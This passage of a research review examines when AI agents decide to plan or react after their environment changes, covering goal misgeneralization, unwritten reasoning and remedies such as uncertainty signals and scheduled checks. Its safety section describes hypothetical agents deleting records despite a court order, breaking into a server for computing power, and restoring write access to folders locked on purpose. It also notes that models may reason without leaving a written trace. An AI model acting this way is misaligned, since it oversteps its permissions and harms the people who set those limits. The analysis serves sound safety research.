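Memorised solutions probably account for many of the errors in the riddle study. To show an error of metacontrol as well, researchers would have to measure how often the models choose to think on genuine and altered riddles, and how much forcing them to think helps on each. If forced thinking helped much more on the altered riddles, but the models chose to think equally rarely on both kinds, their policy would be undervaluing thinking on the altered ones.

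Inattention is a better explanation when evidence of a change is present but the agent never responds to it. It can't explain most of Grok's failures to revise its strategy, because Grok recognised the change in 80% of attempts. It also doesn't explain the answer of 116 in base 7.

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can behave much like one that keeps using an outdated stored answer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills after the change but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

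The same behaviour could come from a habit of running right. A barrier that forces the agent to go left before it can reach the end would help to distinguish this habit from the goal of reaching the end. An agent with that goal should look for a way round, while an agent with only the habit should keep pushing against the barrier.

Wrong goals probably explain little of the failure in Singh and colleagues' tests, because the instructions stated the goal and information about the surroundings recovered most of the lost performance. An agent that gives up early is harder to classify. It may estimate that further reasoning would help little, or its training may have rewarded it for finishing, whether or not the result was correct.

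### Reasoning that nobody can read

A model can work something out without writing it down, so measuring its planning by how much it writes before acting, as researchers often do, can miss some of it. In the riddle study, no model used thinking mode, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro took the large majority of altered riddles literally and looked for tricks in the genuine ones. Its processing distinguished the two kinds without producing any thinking tokens.

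Thinking mode isn't a clean measure either. Hui and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model gained nothing from it because its other mode already included a detailed summary, which may have served some of the same purpose. And as the question about Greece shows, long reasoning may only add confusion.

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue about how advanced AI might pursue goals, one participant suggests that training may encourage a network to plan ahead or reflect on recent observations while it produces words that are easy to predict. If so, a model could reconsider its plan without leaving any sign in the text.

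This makes both kinds of error harder to establish. After a change, a model may plan without writing much, or write a lot to justify an answer it had already stored. Measuring how much a model improves when forced to think is more informative than counting its words. Turning off the written reasoning is less conclusive, because any unwritten reasoning continues.

### Does greater ability help?

There are good arguments on both sides. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argues that AI systems become more capable largely by storing more useful computation, so a more capable system may rely more on what it has learned without relying more on search. For example, a chess program with excellent stored judgements of positions plays far better than one with crude judgements, even if both search in the same way.

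A more capable model could be more vulnerable to change if it relies more on stored answers. Suppose a weaker model's stored answers are right 70% of the time and its planned answers 90%, while a stronger model's are right 95% and 97% of the time. If planning carries a 5-point penalty, the weaker model should always plan, for a net score of 85, and the stronger model should always use stored answers, for a score of 95. Now suppose a change cuts the accuracy of both models' stored answers to 20% but doesn't affect planning. The weaker model keeps planning and still scores 85, but the stronger one drops to 20 if it misses the change.

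The more capable model would score 92 on the changed tasks if it thought about them. To match the weaker model's 85 on those tasks, it would have to detect about 90% of the changes. But its average over all tasks would still be higher than the weaker model's even if it detected none, as long as fewer than about 13% of tasks had changed. Developers who judge models by average performance would therefore have good reason to prefer it.

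The other participant replies that new obstacles are where stored answers help least. An AI that can do original research must often notice that it lacks some knowledge, find a way to get it and revise its plan. It would have practised this in thousands of different situations, so the ability should carry over to most others. On this view, a more capable model has better stored answers and is also better at recognising when they don't apply.

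The disagreement is about how general that ability would be. A system might plan its chess moves but only repeat jokes it has heard, and some models can name a celebrity's mother but can't name the celebrity when given the mother's name. If access to knowledge depends so much on how a question comes up, a model might replan expertly in a laboratory but use stored answers elsewhere. The reply is that methods such as looking for relevant information don't depend much on the subject, so they should work in most settings once a model has learned them well.

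Singh and colleagues' results offer some support for the more optimistic view. GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 77% to 83% of their usual success rate on the changed tasks in the table, while the three weakest models kept 37% to 49%. In the collection where the models' average score on the usual tasks was lowest, GPT-5.5 kept 90%. The selection of tasks favours GPT-5.5 somewhat, because the researchers kept only changed tasks that it could solve. GPT-5.4-mini is an exception, because it had the second-highest score on the usual tasks in the table but adapted less well than the two models just below it.

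The same research also tested the effect of further practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning on unchanged tasks raised an 8B Qwen model's success rate on the usual tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. The gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points, while the model's success rate on changed tasks stayed at about a fifth of its rate on the usual ones. With another training method, ECHO, the model succeeded on 68.7% of the usual tasks and 26.3% of the changed ones, so the ratio rose to 38%. Practice on unchanged tasks left the model much weaker on changed ones, but these results don't show that it made the model more rigid.

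Strong models can also differ greatly in how they handle changes. In the riddle study, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops between genuine and altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. General ability may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model responds to a particular change.

### Safety and reconsidering goals

An agent that rarely reconsiders its plans can keep pursuing an old goal in a new setting where that goal causes harm. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old records to save storage, and a court then orders the company to keep them. If the agent reads about the order but continues deleting, it may destroy evidence. A more capable agent would do more damage before anyone stopped it.

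The same reluctance can protect a good goal. An agent that reconsiders its goal at every step has more chances to be led astray by a misleading message or a clever but faulty argument. If its developers gave it a good goal, they may want it to treat that goal as settled and reconsider only how to achieve it.

But even reconsidering the means can be dangerous. The participants in *Context-dependent consequentialism* discuss a research agent that needs more computing power and could get it by breaking into a server. One thinks the agent might never consider this, because it has learned to combine human research methods and breaking into servers isn't one of them. The other expects the agent's general methods for overcoming obstacles to lead it to look for such options. If the second is right, habits that keep an agent safe in ordinary work may fail when it meets an obstacle and starts to replan.

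Tests that reward adaptation can hide this problem. Singh and colleagues count an agent as having adapted if it completes the original task in the changed environment, for example by restoring write access to a read-only folder. In a real company, somebody may have made that folder read-only on purpose. They acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating a constraint, and propose future tests of whether agents respect limits on access. Similarly, an agent that mistakes a regulation for a technical fault may use its planning ability to get round it. Hui and colleagues' impossible tasks help here because the agent succeeds only by recognising that it can't reach the goal and saying so.

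Developers might try to separate the two kinds of reconsideration by training an agent to correct recent mistakes quickly but seldom question its main goal. That separation would be easiest to maintain in routine work, where most failures have an immediate cause. In difficult work, repeated failure can be a sign that the whole project is a poor way to serve its purpose. An agent must be able to recognise this to abandon a bad plan, but the same ability will sometimes lead it to question goals that its developers wanted it to keep.

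## Ways to make planning respond to change

An agent that has learned to plan too rarely can recover only if something makes it plan again. The trigger may be its own uncertainty, a surprise, a fixed schedule, a message, or a habit learned in training. These triggers rely on different information, so they miss different changes in the environment.

### Uncertainty in the reactive policy

The controller in *When to Plan* tends to plan when the networks in its reactive policy are uncertain about the next move. Estimating this uncertainty takes almost no extra time, because the networks produce the estimate while choosing a move. The method works when a changed situation is unfamiliar enough to make the networks uncertain, but it fails when they choose a wrong move with high confidence.

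In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied such a failure in the platform game whose coin moves away from the right-hand end after training. In the changed game, their agent could ask a supervisor for the next move when its uncertainty was unusually high compared with the original game. Deciding whether to ask for help resembles deciding whether to plan, because in both cases the agent chooses between a quick reaction and a better answer that takes more resources.

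Asking improved the agent's results even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. An agent that asked equally often but at random times did significantly better. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because random requests often came early enough to prevent the mistake.

To measure the room for improvement, the researchers trained two controllers on the changed game. Both did far better than requesting help at random, and their behaviour suggested why the uncertainty signal had come so late. One controller received the screen image and requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It requested help less often with the coin (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and mainly near ledges. The agent's network apparently didn't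 represent the coin at all, because going right had always been enough, so its uncertainty could not respond to a change in the coin. Adding more networks with the same training might not help, because they could all fail to represent the coin.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments with shifts the agents had not seen in training. Requesting the expert at random again worked surprisingly well, and no method was best in more than three environments.

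They also trained controllers directly on the changed environments, and in 15 of the 19 environments these controllers did better when they received the raw observations. Labiosa and Hanna withheld the raw state because they were worried about situations that the controller has never seen. This result doesn't necessarily contradict their decision, because these controllers had practised on the changed environments.

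### Surprise and changed statistics

A surprise detector compares results with expectations and triggers planning when they differ too much. Suppose a driver's trips are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If she plans after any trip worth less than 7, she will have a false alarm about once in 740 trips. But if the average drops to 9, she will need about 44 trips on average to notice.

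Averaging makes the detector more sensitive to small, lasting changes. The average of ten trips has a standard deviation of 0.32, so an equally strict threshold is 9.05. After a drop to 9, the average of the first ten trips will fall below this threshold 56% of the time. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay detection.

No threshold helps when the agent's results stay the same. The bypass in the earlier example improved route B, but the commuter kept taking A and getting 10. To detect the change, she would have to monitor something other than her own trips, such as traffic reports about B.

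Engineers use a related method called event-triggered replanning, in which a system learns to recognise when its plan is no longer valid. According to *When to Plan*, this work assumes an agent that always plans. It therefore helps an agent replace an old plan, but doesn't teach a purely reactive agent when to start planning.

### Planning for the sake of evidence

An agent can also plan occasionally even when it expects planning to be a waste, to check whether that is still true. This requires no warning sign that the environment has changed. However, the agent does some needless planning before the change, and it recovers slowly if it checks rarely.

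The commuter's example shows how to balance the two. Before the bypass opens, each planned trip loses her 0.6 points. Afterwards, she loses 1 point on every trip without planning, and needs about five planned trips to correct her estimate. If she plans on a fraction p of trips and the bypass opens after N trips, her total expected loss is about

0.6 × p × N + 5 × (1/p − 1)

The first term is the needless planning and the second is the slow recovery. The total is smallest when

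p = √(5 / 0.6N) ≈ 2.9/√N

| Trips before the change | Loss when planning on 2% | Loss when planning on 10% | Best rate | Loss at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 251 | 75 | 12.9% | 72 |
| 1,000 | 257 | 105 | 9.1% | 105 |
| 4,200 | 295 | 297 | 4.5% | 219 |
| 20,000 | 485 | 1,245 | 2.0% | 485 |
| 100,000 | 1,445 | 6,045 | 0.9% | 1,090 |

At 4,200 trips, planning on 2% of trips and planning on 10% work about equally well, but a rate between them works better. The best rate is proportional to the square root of how often changes occur, so it only halves when changes become four times rarer. A commuter who expects a change after 1,000 trips when it comes after 20,000 will lose about 2.4 times the minimum possible, and the opposite mistake is about equally bad.

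The best rate also depends on how much planning is worth after the change. Suppose the change makes planning worth 100 points a trip instead of 1. One planned trip would then be enough to correct her estimate. With 20,000 trips before the change, the best rate would rise from 2% to about 9%. An agent that could do serious damage by missing a change should therefore check more often than its ordinary gains and losses would justify.

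Random requests for help did well in both studies above because the expert knew the changed environment and each request immediately improved the agent's behaviour. Planning to gather evidence, by contrast, helps mainly later, once the agent learns that planning has become worthwhile. The agent won't learn this if its planner uses an outdated model.

### Learning how often things change

How often an agent should check for changes depends on how often they happen, which the agent can try to learn. Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, tested whether people learn this separately for different places. Participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines in each of two imaginary casinos. In one casino, the better machine stayed the same throughout a block. In the other, it switched every 16 to 24 visits. The researchers moved participants between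 the casinos at random, so that participants could not simply adapt to a long stable or unstable period.

People revised their estimates faster in the changeable casino. In a second experiment, with 51 people, the evidence for this difference was stronger in the last block than in the first, as expected if people gradually learned how fast to revise their estimates in each casino.

In a third experiment, both casinos became equally changeable without warning, and people still showed traces of the old difference. A learned expectation of change can therefore become outdated too. The experiments measured how fast people learned from results, not how much they planned, but an agent could use the same kind of expectation to decide how often to check.

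This remedy is weakest for the first change after a long stable period, because all the agent's experience suggests that checking is pointless. Giving old evidence less weight over time partly solves this. In the earlier calculation, a commuter who chose at random according to her uncertainty planned on 2.3% of trips after 16 planned trips, and on only 0.13% after 36. If old evidence fades so that she never has more than 16 trips' worth, she will keep planning on at least 2.3% of trips as long as her average estimate stays the same. The evidence should fade with every trip, including those without planning, so that she becomes less certain the longer she goes without checking.

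### Planning on a schedule

A schedule needs only a clock or a count of actions. If the commuter plans on every fiftieth trip, she plans as often as someone who plans on a random 2% of trips. But her fifth planned trip after the change comes after about 225 trips on average instead of 250, because the gaps between her planned trips are never unusually long.

She could also plan on five trips in a row out of every 250. The total amount of planning would be the same, but she would wait only about 125 trips on average for the next batch. An unlucky batch could leave her estimate below zero, and she would then have to wait for another. She could reduce that risk by continuing the batch while the results are better than expected.

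An agent that plans at fixed intervals can miss changes that recur on a regular schedule. For example, a commuter who plans only on Mondays won't discover a bypass that is open from Tuesday to Friday. A fixed schedule also doesn't account for how useful planning would be at a given moment or what resources it would take. In the racetrack tests of Budd and colleagues, even the best fixed ratio of planning to acting did clearly worse than the learned controller. But in their radiation environment, a learned controller that could plan only at the start did not significantly outperform the best fixed ratio. A simple schedule can therefore match a learned rule that is too restricted. But Budd and colleagues had to try several ratios to find the best one, and a change in the environment could make a different ratio best.

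Frequent scheduled planning can also do harm, as it did to the language-model agents that kept changing their plans.

### Telling the agent

A message can reach the agent before it makes a mistake. If the commuter's phone reminds her on Monday morning that she has a new office, she can plan before she leaves. A surprise detector might react only when she reaches the old building. The message takes little effort to read, but someone has to know about the change, realise it matters to the agent and send the message in time. False messages can cause needless planning or lead the agent towards a harmful goal.

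The agent must also have learned to use information about a changed goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a grid world in which the state always contains the goal's coordinates. A policy trained with the goal in one place can keep going there after the goal moves, even though its input includes the new coordinates. During training, it could succeed without using them. A designer could avoid this by making every announced change of goal trigger planning automatically, whatever the controller has learned.

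One round of planning may be enough for a new goal, because the agent can store the new route, but not when a change makes planning worthwhile on every trip. If a message about the bypass leads the commuter to plan once, her estimate of planning's value rises on average from −0.6 to −0.44. That is still negative, so she stops planning again. The message should also make her less certain of that estimate, or prompt her to plan on several trips.

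Specific messages seem to help more than general warnings. When Singh and colleagues told language-model agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered most of their lost performance. But in the bee experiment, a warning that the bees might change did little for people in the learning trap.

Even after a message, an agent may not have time to work out everything again. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, consider a city that has to reposition its ambulances during unexpected congestion. Their method combines old stored values with a new search, and chooses the action with the highest

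α × (old value) + (1 − α) × (value from the new search)

Suppose a driver's stored values are 10 for the motorway and 6 for the back road. The motorway closes, and a search with an updated map gives 0 for the motorway and 6 for the back road. If the stored values get weight α and the search values get 1 − α, the combined values are 10α and 6. The driver takes the back road if α is below 0.6. Above that, she chooses the closed motorway because of its outdated stored value, even though she has planned with a correct map.

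The method did better than several alternatives in simulated environments when search time was short. Old values are most useful after small changes, and Pettet and colleagues proved a limit on how far the correct values can move:

γηR / (1 − γ)²

where η measures the change in where actions lead, R is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the weight on later rewards. On a frozen lake that becomes slippery, a move that always went the right way now does so only a third of the time, which makes η 4/3. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 120, although no value can exceed 10. It therefore gives no practical assurance in this case, and Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose. The method also searches before every action, so it improves what the agent does with a plan but doesn't help it decide whether to plan.

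### Training across many shifts

Developers can train a controller on many changes so that it learns which cues indicate that planning has become useful. Without this practice, it may learn not to plan at all. When Labiosa and Hanna varied the share of tasks that were familiar to the reactive policy, the controller's use of reactive moves rose and fell roughly in step with that share. When every task was familiar, the controller learned to always react.

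However, developers don't know which shifts will occur. To approximate an unknown shift, Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak copy of their agent on only a few tasks. They then used the original agent as the expert and chose the rule for requesting help that worked best for this pair. Developers could do something similar for planning by training the controller with a weakened reactive policy, so that the controller regularly encounters situations where reacting fails.

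Rules chosen this way did better than simple fixed rules in 14 of the 19 environments. Choosing them on the real changed environments instead usually improved results only slightly more. But the procedure requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do after the shift, and Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not make the weak copy fail about as badly. The rules were also too simple. In ten environments, controllers trained directly on the changed tasks did much better.

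Training an agent across environmental shifts takes more computing and may teach it to plan more than its usual environment requires. The agent can still be unprepared for shifts outside the range it trained on.

### Planning when the model may be wrong

The remedies so far can make an agent plan, but its model of the world may be wrong. Callaway and colleagues' tutor, for example, taught people a planning strategy that a program had computed from an accurate model of the spider game. If the model had been wrong, the strategy might have led people to look in the wrong places.

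Later work on such tutors allowed for this. The program starts with a person's description of the environment, d, and works out how likely each possible environment, e, is to be the real one:

P(e | d) is proportional to P(e) × P(d | e)

where P(e) is how common that environment is and P(d | e) is how likely a person in it would be to give that description. The program then looks for the strategy with the best average score across the possible environments, after subtracting the cost of planning. Suppose the description is right with probability 0.8. A strategy that earns 50 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong averages 40, so a strategy that earns 45 either way is better.

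The test used a flight-planning game with three rows of locations. Each row had one location with an especially large gain or loss, but the description often put it in the wrong place. The ordinary strategy inspected the three locations named in the description and stopped. The robust strategy kept searching each row until it found the large gain or loss. With the same learning method, allowing for errors in the description raised the average score from 42.5 to 53.3.

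The researchers also recruited 357 people to compare the two kinds of tutor. People taught the robust strategy later scored 41.6 per round, compared with 33.1 for those taught the ordinary strategy and 36.2 for those who had only practised. The tutors used different learning methods, so allowing for errors may not explain the whole difference. The researchers excluded people who made no clicks in more than half of the test rounds, some of whom may have undervalued planning.

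The program had exact information about the kinds of mistake in the descriptions, and the real environment was always among the possibilities it covered. It would not have these advantages after a change its designers hadn't imagined. The strategies also dealt mainly with where to look, but an agent that has stopped planning first needs something to prompt it to look.

*A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) addresses the more general problem of deciding when to think while still learning how the world works. The agent tracks its beliefs about the world and how far ahead it has planned. Acting can change both the world and those beliefs, whereas thinking changes only how far ahead the agent has planned.

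One application is choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose machine A has paid out three times in five tries and machine B is untried. If the agent initially assumes that all odds are equally likely, it estimates a 4/7 chance of winning on A and a 1/2 chance on B. With ten rounds left and no further thinking, it would choose A and expect 10 × 4/7 ≈ 5.71 wins.

If the agent thinks one step ahead about B, it can predict that a win would raise B's estimated chance of winning to 2/3, and that after a loss it could return to A, whose estimated chance is 4/7. Trying B is then worth 0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 4/7) = 6.07 wins. The agent detects this benefit only if it thinks ahead. Accordingly, agents in Godara and Alemán's simulations explored less when thinking carried a larger penalty.

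This could make a learning trap worse. An agent that undervalues thinking may not work out that an unfamiliar option is worth trying, and so may miss the evidence that would correct its stored values. Godara and Alemán did not test this, because their machines' odds never changed. They also had to use approximations even for two machines, because the number of possible states grows so fast. Their framework defines the problem precisely, but it is not yet a practical controller for a changing environment.

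### Matching remedies to causes

Few of these remedies have been tested on changes absent from the controller's training. Uncertainty signals and random checks have been, but with agents that asked for help rather than planned. Singh and colleagues tested messages on agents facing unfamiliar changes, but they measured task success, not whether the messages led the agents to plan at the right times.

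| Remedy | Cause of undervalued planning that it addresses | Shifts it can miss | Test on a shift new to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the reactive policy | Stored answers look reliable | Changes in things the policy ignores | Yes, for requests for help |
| Surprise detector | Stored answers look reliable | Better alternatives and new goals | None for controlling planning |
| Learned expectation of change | Too little evidence about planning | The first change after a long calm | Only for people's learning rates |
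| Occasional planning | Too little evidence about planning | Brief changes between checks | Yes, for random requests for help |
| Scheduled planning | Unchanged cues and too little evidence | Changes that fall between checks | No, only new problems of a familiar kind |
| Explicit message | Unchanged cues | Changes that nobody reports | Yes, for success on the task |
| Training across shifts | Unchanged cues | Changes outside the training range | Yes, for requests for help |
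| Strategies that allow for a wrong model | Misleading cues about where to look | Errors that the designers did not consider | No, only errors of an expected kind |
| Deciding when to think while learning the odds | Too little evidence, in principle | Changing odds, in the version tested | No |
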